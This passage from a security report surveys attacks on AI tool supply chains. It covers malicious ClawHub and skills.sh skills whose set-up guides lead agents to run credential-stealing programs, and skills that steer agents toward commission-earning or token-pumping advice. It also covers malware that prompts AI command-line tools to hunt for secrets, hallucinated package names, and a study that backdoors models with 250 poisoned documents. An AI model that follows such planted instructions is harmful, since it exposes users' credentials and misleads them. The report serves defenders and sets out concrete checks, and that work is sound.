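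### False prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its registry of skills. Early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News. In February, Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

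The 335 skills had professional documentation with a section on prerequisites. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan, and run a program from it that could record keystrokes. Mac users had to copy a script from a web page into the command line, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

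Much of this was ordinary deception of people through an AI skill, and ClawHavoc did not depend on a model confusing data with commands. A coding agent could also have followed the instructions, and Unit 42 describes a later version in which one does. Three other malicious skills used a similar fake installer. Only the remaining three of the 341 had hostile code in the skill itself. Two hid it in a working market search function, and the third posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address.

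Koi counted 111 skills that posed as tools for cryptocurrency wallets. This bait suits mass attacks because stolen cryptocurrency is easier to keep than money from a bank account. As in the FakeGit campaign, the attacker had little to develop, because the malware could be rented for $500 to $1,000 a month.

The 341 malicious skills made up 12 percent of the registry, but nearly all came from one campaign, and the figure doesn't show how many people installed them. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or just under 8 percent. Bitdefender, another security company, had classed about 17 percent of the skills it analysed from the first weeks as malicious. The share depends heavily on the date of the count because the registry nearly quadrupled within weeks.

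ClawHub responded by adding a button for reporting skills and then automatic screening. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two repeated the false-prerequisite trick with new malware, and one of these had a "Pass" verdict until mid-May. Another had 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after the hostile instructions, because many scanners skip very large files.

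The last two of the five skills exploited the agent for profit without installing malware. One gave financial advice. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and directed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and thus the advice, at any time without touching the installed skill. The other skill directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a token that the operator had already bought. Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't give a failure rate for the screening.

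### A skill with a changing link

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested whether the usual signs of trust would expose a hostile skill. According to The Hacker News, AIR wrote a skill that built web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, or user endorsements. The collection's owner accepted it after a few days, and anyone who looked up the skill then saw the whole collection's star count. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketing and sales staff.

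Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file that AIR had left on GitHub. It instructed the agent to read the tool's documentation at a link, treat it as authoritative, install anything that was missing and spare the user the technical details. The file contained no hostile code, and Hoppe points out that a careful author of an honest skill might write the same instructions. The only false part was the link, which led to a website that AIR controlled.

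At first, that website showed Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says about 26,000 agents ran it, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody has confirmed that figure. The company was also about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills, which it advertised at the end of its report. There is better evidence for the weakness AIR exploited. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got hostile skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by another registry, skills.sh. An attacker can run such a scanner privately and revise the skill until it passes, much as participants in the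 email contest revised their messages.

A scanner that followed every link would not fully solve the problem either, because it would have seen the harmless documentation on the day of the check. AIR never had to alter the skill, so comparing the installed copy with the approved one would have shown no difference.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

The following month, a criminal used a similar method on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that came with several useful skills, to a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The attacker had not yet changed the skill files.

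On 11 July, the attacker added a hostile set-up guide to the skills. The main files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the guide. The guide presented the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and had the agent download and run a program. That program searched more than 100 locations for credentials, including cloud keys and the settings of coding agents, and sent what it found to the attacker.

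The attacker also put the credential-stealing code into two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, although PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July. The hostile skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on the skills registry's trending list. Zenity came across them on 1 August while analysing a large batch of skills for a conference talk, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Several people and companies watch new Python packages around the clock, but few seem to have been watching skills.

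By then, the skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total, which Zenity warns isn't a count of users. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. In August, individual skills showed nearly 300,000 each. Most installations therefore probably included all six skills, which would put the number of separate installations closer to 300,000. Some of those may be repeats by the same user or by automated systems. An installation did no harm unless the agent opened the guide and ran the program, or reached the hostile code by another path, and Zenity doesn't know how often that happened.

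The change affected new users more than early ones. Help Net Security notes that skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, so a person who installed a clean copy on 5 July and didn't update it still had a clean copy. With postmark-mcp, by contrast, a later version could reach existing users automatically. The harmless period on skills.sh mainly built up a high install count, which made the later, hostile copies look popular.

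TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved. Whoever reserved the names may be preparing more campaigns, but the empty packages have not yet harmed anyone.

### What the surveys count

Individual cases can't show which of the four attacks is most common. Between July and October 2026, Ox analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the following shares from that analysis.

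| Kind of component | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs at install or import |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Flagged skills | 26% | 0% |

These are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't show how common the problems are among all components. If Ox had, hypothetically, flagged 500 out of 50,000 MCP servers, tool poisoning or prompt injection would have appeared in 110 of the flagged servers, or about one in 450 servers overall. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number of flagged servers or skills, so the overall prevalence can't be calculated from these figures.

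The zero for skills also needs careful interpretation, because installing a package can run code automatically, while installing a skill normally just copies files. Snyk, another security company, treats a skill's set-up instructions as the counterpart of a package's install script. The ClawHavoc skills led to conventional malware, but a person or an agent had to run it after reading the instructions, so these skills would probably count as zero in this column. Ox's result means that hostile skills work through their text, but they may still often end with malware on the machine. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44 percent of skills, apparently again counting only those it had flagged.

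According to the same report, 82 percent were malicious in the first version that Ox observed. The article does not specify what the figure covers, but it follows two sentences about MCP servers. It can't be 82 percent of all MCP servers, so it presumably refers to the flagged ones. If so, postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills were exceptions, and most attackers do not release harmless versions first.

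There are two reasons not to dismiss later changes. Ox began observing in July, so the first version it saw of an older tool may not have been the first published, and some of the 82 percent could have changed before then. The figure also counts tools instead of victims. Suppose 82 tools are hostile from the start and get 50 installs each, while 18 start clean and get 1,000 each before anyone notices. The 18 would account for 18,000 of 22,100 installs, or about four-fifths. These numbers are also invented, but attackers start with a clean version because it should attract more users.

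The example company therefore needs to examine each tool before first installing it, because an alert that compares each version with the last one won't flag a tool that was hostile from the start. It also needs to watch for updates, since a tool can change a month after a careful first review. Ox's figure suggests that the company would encounter more of the hostile tools at the first review.

ESET's survey covers more skills in less detail. Palmer reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories during the first half of 2026. The number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. If 900,000 is the right total for both, about 2.8 percent were suspicious and 0.3 percent malicious at the end of the period. Both shares are far below Koi's 12 percent for ClawHub, probably because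 ESET looked at many repositories and Koi looked at one that was under attack at the time. The fivefold rise in blocked skills doesn't necessarily mean that the danger rose fivefold, because the number of skills was growing quickly and ESET may have become better at recognising malicious ones.

ESET's "suspicious" group includes legitimate tools that an attacker could adapt, such as software for testing a company's defences. Other audits also group careless work with hostile work. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) is based on thousands of collected skills, hundreds of which the researchers reviewed by hand. They derived eight categories of threat and built scanners that combine fixed rules with the judgment of language models. The scanners look for vulnerable as well as malicious behaviour, so a skill that stores a password badly can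 appear in the same results as one that steals it.

Noma's audit measured what skills and MCP servers can do. Most of the widely used skills it studied had at least one risky characteristic, and many MCP servers could run arbitrary code. But developers often install a tool because it can run code, so these findings provide little evidence of how many publishers have bad intentions. They are more useful for estimating the damage an attacker could do after misleading an agent.

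### Checks for this route

The cases differ in which check would have stopped them.

| Case | Full review before first use | Fixed version | Alert when the description changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' adding tool | Yes | No, hostile from the start | No |
| postmark-mcp | Not if the review came before version 1.0.16 | Yes, if fixed at a clean version | No, only the code changed |
| False prerequisites on ClawHub | Yes | No, hostile from the start | No |
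| AIR's skill | Only if the reviewer checked who owned the link | No, the skill stayed the same | No |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | Not if the review came before 11 July | Yes, if fixed at a clean version | Only if the alert covers every file |

The example company should first find out which servers, plugins and skills its agents already have, since developers may have added many without telling anyone. It can then add the acceptable ones to its list of approved AI tools and have agents install only from an internal collection of reviewed copies. Reviewers should give little weight to star counts, install counts and clean scans, because the attackers and researchers described above obtained all three.

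A reviewer needs to read all the text the model will receive, including anything the application normally hides from users, and open every secondary file in a skill. They should also check that each link's domain belongs to the organisation it appears to belong to. A genuine Stitch link, for example, would have led to a Google address. If a tool links to set-up instructions, it is safest to copy the reviewed version into the internal collection and remove the link, so that nobody outside can change what the agent reads. Prerequisites should get the same review as the tool itself, whether a person or an agent installs them.

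Local MCP servers should run at a fixed version, never at "latest". The company can also wait before accepting a new version of a tool, unless it contains an urgent security fix. ThaiCERT was warning about postmark-mcp two weeks after its hostile version appeared, so a company that waited longer than that would have had time to hear about it before installing. Waiting helps less when nobody is checking the tool for problems, as happened for three weeks on skills.sh.

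Fixed versions do not help with remote servers, because the company never receives their code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67 percent of the MCP servers in Ox's figures ran on the publisher's infrastructure, where outsiders cannot check the code. For sensitive tasks, such as sending email or reading customer records, the company should prefer a server it can run itself or a remote one from a supplier it already trusts with that data.

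An organization can monitor a remote server's tool descriptions for changes. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small firm's system that stores a digital fingerprint of every approved tool, a short code that changes if the tool's name, description or input format changes. Each day, the system compares current fingerprints with the stored ones and raises an alert if any differ. It also searches the text for signs of tool poisoning, such as requests for secrets, references to other tools and invisible characters. The scan caught all 20 hostile tools that the firm had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. The test was small, and the firm wrote both the attacks and the scanner. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that a plainly worded attack could get through, and that a tool already hostile when first approved would become the standard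 for later comparisons.

Keeping trusted and untrusted tools in separate agents limits the damage from attacks these checks miss. Shadowing works because one model sees the descriptions of all connected servers, so an agent that sends email should not also connect to an experimental server. Developers can try new tools in an isolated environment without cloud keys or customer data. Approval dialogs should show the full input of a tool call, including the recipients of a message, because the short summary in Cursor's dialog hid a stolen key.

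Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outgoing connections with its documentation and treating any undocumented address as a warning. That check could have exposed the program in the Paperclip skills, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, which sent its copies through the same email service as the legitimate messages. Koi therefore advises searching the email logs for the hidden recipient.

Removing a hostile tool from the registry does not remove it from the company's machines. Someone has to delete every installed copy and find out whether the hostile part ever ran. If it did, Zenity advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised. It also advises replacing all credentials within reach whenever the company can't rule out that it ran. Ruling this out can be difficult for skills. Noma points out that calls to an MCP server leave a record of inputs and outputs, whereas a skill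 takes effect inside the model's reasoning. An investigator may find the command an agent ran without being able to tell which skill prompted it, so the company should keep a dated record of the skills each agent had loaded.

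## Software packages, models and training data

Most of the outside software on a developer's machine is packages, ready-made pieces of code that other programs build on. MCP servers and skills are only a small part. A package usually depends on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so the example company's developers run code by many people they have never heard of.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on that registry arrives in new packages that attackers hope someone will install. The more serious attacks insert hostile code into a package that is already popular. The attacker then doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it, because users routinely fetch new versions.

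A package's maintainers usually keep its source code on GitHub. When they release a version, a build system (a set of automated jobs) tests the code, packs it and uploads it to the registry. The upload often requires a token, a secret string that proves the right to publish. An attacker who steals the token can upload their own version under the genuine name. The next machine that installs or updates the package runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions, during installation or when a program first loads the package. The attack fails if the registry has already removed the version, or if the user has set the installer to keep an older one.

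AI developers are good targets for attacks through compromised packages. AI libraries change quickly, so developers often install the newest version, and an agent framework can bring in many other packages. A developer's machine also tends to hold keys for paid AI models, the company's cloud account and its source code. If it also holds a token for publishing packages, the attacker can use that token to compromise another package.

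### QUIETVAULT and the Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the maintainers' account of how an attacker published hostile versions of it. On GitHub, any user can propose a change to a public project. One of Nx's automated jobs checked the titles of these proposals in an unsafe way that let commands in a title run. The job had the project's own permissions, which included write access because of an old GitHub default. The attacker used a hostile title to obtain that access, replaced a script and started the publishing job, which exposed the npm token used to publish Nx.

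The hostile versions appeared on 26 August 2025 and stayed on npm for four hours. The maintainers recognised them as fakes because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. But npm did not require one, so anyone could install them.

The malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT, searched for credentials and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. It also looked for AI command-line tools on the machine. According to Kutscher, if it found one, it used a prewritten prompt to make the tool search for configuration files. The attacker could therefore search with a program that was already installed and that reads files as part of its legitimate use.

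The malware's attempts to use AI tools often failed. GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked credentials, found at least one AI client on 33 percent of the compromised systems. The malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems, but only 95 tools, or 26 percent, wrote the requested list of files. Some explicitly refused, and GitGuardian believes that many did, but others may not have been working. QUIETVAULT also collected tokens without AI, so a refusal did not protect the user. The attacker first got in through code that ran at installation, and tried to steer the AI tool only afterwards.

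Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one company in more detail. A developer opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the QUIETVAULT malware. It published the developer's GitHub token, and someone used the token the same day. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 was searching the company's GitHub environment, where it extracted an automated account's credentials.

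That account could obtain temporary keys to the company's Amazon cloud, because the cloud trusted jobs that ran on GitHub. The keys were for deploying software, but they could also be used to create new roles. UNC6426 created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the first infection. It then copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private repositories public. The company noticed after three days and removed the intruders. If the deployment role had only been able to update existing systems, UNC6426 could not have used the stolen token to gain administrator rights this way.

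### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application use models from many AI providers through one interface. It therefore often runs on machines that hold keys for several providers. It has 15 to 20 million installs a week, according to PyPI.

Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) traces the LiteLLM compromise to an earlier attack on Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. After compromising Trivy on 19 March 2026, the attackers spread a worm on npm and tampered with another scanner, Checkmarx KICS, before they reached LiteLLM on 24 March. Three days later, they compromised telnyx, a library for telephone services.

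Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, give two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the jobs in the build system shared one environment, and that environment permanently contained the publishing credentials. The hostile copy of Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token, although a scanner never needs to publish anything.

The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so a developer who inspected the code there would have found nothing wrong. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, where applications often keep their AI keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists an extra file in the later version, of a type that Python can run whenever it starts. If that version was installed, the malware could run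 even if no program used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions, which fits the longer time much better. That is about 780 downloads a minute over 152 minutes, or almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all its versions. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installs took the newest version automatically.

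As with postmark-mcp, the download count doesn't show how many organisations were affected. The maintainers name no victims, but Fortune (2026) names Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, which the downloads make plausible but don't confirm. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach also exposed data belonging to Mercor's customers, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

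Some victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM. The maintainers said that agent frameworks and MCP servers could install it as a dependency. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build instructions specified the exact version of every package.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. On an infected machine, it looks for an npm publishing token, lists the packages that the token's owner can publish, and uploads new versions that contain the worm. If another maintainer installs one of these versions, the worm can infect that maintainer's packages too.

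A package worm's growth depends on how quickly someone removes each infected version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 machines install an infected version and one in 2,000 has a usable publishing token. The worm can then spread through the packages of five new publishers, and from each of them to more. If the registry removes each infected version after 1,000 installs, the worm gains an average of half a publisher per version, and the outbreak dies out.

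The Shai-Hulud worm first appeared in September 2025, a few weeks after the Nx attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages across three npm incidents that year, including Nx. The table shows how the worm and other large compromises have continued since.

| Date | Attack | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Trivy, then LiteLLM and telnyx | More than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM |
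| May 2026 | Shai-Hulud in the AntV packages | 639 hostile versions in an hour |
| August 2026 | A Shai-Hulud variant called ChainDrop | 444 packages |
| September 2026 | The same worm file as in May | 4 packages |
| October 2026 | Tensorlake's software kit, linked to Shai-Hulud | 1 package |
| November 2026 | A credential stealer planted through hijacked GitHub accounts | 8,093 repositories altered |

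Antipov (2026) gives the August figure in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* and also reports that the packages get two billion downloads a month. That is probably their usual total, and far fewer people would have downloaded the infected versions. Earlier in August, Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, linked an outbreak across hundreds of packages to one compromised GitHub account.

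By September, npm was holding each new version for five to fifteen minutes while an automated system checked it. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the worm got through anyway, in a file identical to the one from May. The security company Aikido pointed out that a scanner can catch an exact copy just by looking up the file's fingerprint. Judging by its name, one of the four packages was an MCP server.

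Attackers have also adapted the worm to AI development. Aikido's warning signs include changes to the settings of Claude and the VS Code editor, which can restart the malware after someone deletes the package. In October, attackers compromised the kit that developers use to connect to Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents in isolation. The isolation did not protect developers, because they install the kit on their own machines and servers. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the malware tried to steal the settings of several AI tools, along with npm and GitHub tokens.

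Researchers detected the Tensorlake version about 11 minutes after publication. The package has about 12,000 downloads a week, so at its average rate only about 13 people or build systems would have downloaded it by then. Under some conditions, the malware would try to erase the user's files if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. A company that finds it should therefore stop the malware or shut down the machine first, then revoke the tokens from another machine.

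ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) describes a separate npm worm that had reached 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. The worm used AI coding assistant features that run code automatically, and hid in files of about 13 megabytes, which GitHub's search did not index.

The November attack shows how earlier thefts can lead to later ones. According to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), an attacker with the credentials of 4,837 GitHub accounts inserted a script that stole AI keys and many other secrets. The script ran in at least 1,806 repositories. Accounts hit by an attack in October were about a thousand times as likely as others to be used in this one, although Aikido has not attributed both to the same attacker. The attacker usually reversed the changes within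 minutes and deleted the logs, so a project that looks clean may still have lost its secrets.

### Packages that coding agents choose

A developer may install a few packages at the start of a project and then leave them unchanged, but coding agents install packages whenever a task seems to need one, often without anyone reading the list. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports measurements by Bloom Security across dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies.

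The Next Web published this as a contributed article, and its figures come from Bloom, which sells protection against such installations. Bloom gives two to three direct installations a day for developers' machines, or at most 90 a month. The monthly total reaches 350 only if that rate applies to each of the roughly five agents on such a machine.

Models sometimes generate code that calls for a package that does not exist but has a plausible name. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect these nonexistent names, and publish malware under some of them. The next agent that generates one of those names and tries to install the package will get the malware instead of an error.

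Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package the models recommended. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open models did not exist. They also repeated a sample of the requests ten times each, and 43 percent of the invented names appeared every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker gains nothing from a name that appears only once.

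Those models are now several generations old, and they answered from memory. An agent in 2026 can look up a name in the registry before installing it, so the rates are probably much lower now. But the lookup catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it. The test with companies' llms.txt files showed that agents will install an unfamiliar package if something points to it.

Even a low rate of invented package names could matter at the volumes Bloom reports. If one in a thousand names were invented, a developer's machine with 350 installations a month would request a nonexistent package about once every three months. Fifty such machines would make about 17 of these requests a month. Each request would be harmless unless an attacker had registered that name.

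### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

After their compromises, Nx and LiteLLM both moved to Trusted Publishing. With this method, the registry records which repository may publish a package and issues a short-lived permission when that repository's build system requests one. The project no longer stores a permanent publishing token, so an attacker who reads the build system's stored secrets won't find one to steal.

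Bloom found that npm identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent number. Someone else can take a GitHub name after its owner renames or deletes the account. Presumably, a stranger who claimed an abandoned name could have published new versions of the package without stealing anything. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. They averaged fewer than 7,000 lifetime downloads each, while LiteLLM has at least 15 million a week, so the flaw affected mostly obscure packages. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them, but a vulnerable package isn't necessarily malicious. Trusted Publishing is still safer than a permanent token, because it would have kept the LiteLLM attackers from getting the credential they used.

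### Model files and container registries

The example company's model server also depends on packages, and it loads a model from a registry. A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model answers any questions.

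Safetensors, a file format from the model registry Hugging Face, stores only a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading a Safetensors file does not run any code. It does not protect users from other files in the model's folder, such as the Python code that some models need, which runs if the user allows it. The format also cannot show whether someone has trained the weights to behave badly.

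Scans of Hugging Face have found some clearly hostile files and many more that are only suspicious. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models with harmful code, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI, reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The scan covered 1.41 million repositories, so if each flagged model was in a different repository, about 3.7 percent of repositories had one. The share that is malicious can't be estimated well from this figure, because a pickle file can call an unusual function for an innocent reason.

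The scanners also miss some attacks. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. The attacker had compressed them in an unusual way and damaged the pickle data after the malicious code. The scanner failed on the damaged file, but Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the error.

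An attacker may also get in through a private container registry, where many companies store container images, some with models inside, for their servers to download. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 such registries exposed on the internet, twice as many as in 2023. About 70 percent allowed outsiders to write to them. An attacker could replace an image or a model in one of these registries and wait for the company's servers to download and run it.

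The registries contained 1,453 AI models, so most of the registries may have had nothing to do with AI. Trend Micro does not report how many registries someone had tampered with. A company can protect its own registry by requiring a password and keeping it off the internet, but it can do little about a stolen token at someone else's project.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also publish text or images in the hope that an AI developer will train a model on them. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. This attack is slow because the developer has to collect the material without filtering it out, and training may take months. The attacker also can't easily check whether it worked until someone releases the model.

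In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

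The attack worked reliably with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text. Anyone could put that many pages on the web, although getting them into a particular developer's data is harder.

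The experiment has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but gives the attacker no access. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and a backdoor that made an agent send out files might need more documents or fail. Commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and further training after the first stage might remove the backdoor.

To set off a backdoor in the example company's model, an outsider would have to get the trigger phrase into a customer's document or another text that the model reads. Someone who can do that could try an ordinary prompt injection straight away. The backdoor would raise the success rate, but the attacker would have to wait months for it, and the model would still need tools that can reach something valuable. Poisoning is therefore more useful for changing what a model recommends or how it writes code than for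 breaking into a company.

### Checks for this route

The company can guard directly against hostile versions of genuine packages by waiting before it adopts a new version, pinning the versions it uses, and requiring a signed build record.

| Case | Waiting three days | Fixed versions with hashes | Requiring a signed build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Would have worked, since npm removed the packages after 4 hours | Would have worked, except where a plugin fetched the newest version itself | Would have worked, because the fakes had none |
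| LiteLLM | Would have worked, since PyPI acted after 2 hours 32 minutes | Did work for the official container image | Not available, because the project adopted Trusted Publishing only later |
| Trusted Publishing flaw | Would work only if someone noticed in time | Would work until the next update | Might fail, because npm would accept the wrong repository |

The evidence is strongest for waiting before installing new releases. PyPI recommends a delay of about three days, which developers can set once for a whole machine so that it also covers packages an agent installs. In the telnyx case, 3 hours and 42 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. Reports from trusted researchers triggered that quarantine automatically, but the time from first report to quarantine was still 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM, which was quarantined manually. Registries have become quicker, but a machine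 that always takes the newest version can still install a malicious release before it is quarantined.

Waiting to install new versions works less well if everyone does it. PyPI received thirteen reports from users about the LiteLLM versions, and would probably have received fewer if nobody had installed them early. Researchers who scan new uploads can partly replace those users, as they did for Tensorlake. Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating packages, exempt security fixes from the delay by default.

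Fixing package versions protects software that already uses safe ones. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in, and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. Version numbers alone give weaker protection because they can't reveal that a file has changed. During the attack on LiteLLM, roughly half of its usual installs kept an older version and so avoided the malware.

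The lock file should also cover the build system, where a scanner without a pinned version let LiteLLM's attackers in. It should cover editor plugins too, unless the company stops them from fetching packages on their own. Pinning a version doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the developer chose it, which is the risk when attackers register package names that AI models have invented.

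Of these barriers, signed build records have the weakest evidence that they block attacks. They helped Nx's maintainers recognise the fake packages but did not prevent any installations, because installers did not require them. A record also proves only where a package was built. In the November attack, the attacker changed 7,309 existing build jobs from inside the projects, and a package from one of those jobs could have carried a genuine record. The company should require a record where a publisher normally provides one and treat its sudden absence as a warning.

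Coding agents should get their packages, like their tools, from an internal collection that follows these rules. If an agent asks for a package new to the company, a person should check who publishes it and how long it has existed. Blocking install scripts also helps, though it would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, where the malware was in the library itself. For models, the company should prefer safetensors, refuse extra code that nobody has read, and load any remaining pickle files on a machine without credentials or internet access.

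## Exposed servers, stolen credentials and connected vendors

Most of the attacks described so far work only if the target reads or installs something. An attacker can often skip that step by connecting to a server a company has left open to the internet, signing in with a leaked key, or using access the company gave to a supplier. AI systems run on ordinary servers and accounts, so these older methods work on them too, even if the model makes no mistake.

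AI systems can also be more rewarding targets. A server for building agents often stores keys for several AI providers, cloud accounts and databases, and a server that runs models may have processors worth renting out.

### How AI servers end up on the internet

The example company's model server should accept requests only from the company's own applications. If a developer sets it to accept connections from any address so that a colleague can try it, anyone else on the office network can connect too, or anyone on the internet if the server runs on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall.

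Many AI programs don't require a password by default, because their makers expected them to run on a private network. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, is an example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also makes authorisation optional. A stranger who finds an open model server can use its hardware for free, and one who finds an open MCP server can call its tools, which may include searching a customer database.

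Exposed servers often begin as experiments. The security company CrowdSec, in *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), describes servers that started as internal prototypes and became reachable from the internet without attracting much attention. Developers usually run these servers, so the security team may not know they exist.

Attackers look for exposed model servers. Amazon runs decoys that imitate these servers, and the decoys received requests from attackers' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

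### Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI workloads over many machines. It runs code sent to its dashboard, and anyone who can reach the dashboard can send code without a password. This weakness is known as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developer, Anyscale, says it is not a flaw because Ray is meant only for tightly controlled networks. Anyscale has therefore never directly fixed it, so users have no safe version to install.

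Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that most scanning tools did not report the weakness because it was disputed, so many owners never got a warning. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign against Ray servers from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo found that attackers had compromised thousands of servers.

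*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) traces a second campaign by a different group. The attackers first sent a small job to many addresses. Any server that ran the job contacted a machine the attackers were watching, which showed them which servers were vulnerable. They then sent larger jobs and read Ray's error messages to find out why some had failed. Once a job worked, they used Ray's scheduler to run it on every machine in the cluster.

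The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They preferred clusters with Nvidia A100 processors, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, so renting ten would cost $720 to $960 a day. To avoid attention, they used only about 60 percent of the ordinary processors and hid their use of the A100s from Ray's display. They also shut down rival miners. On 5 November 2025, GitLab removed the account that distributed their malware, and they had a replacement on GitHub within five days.

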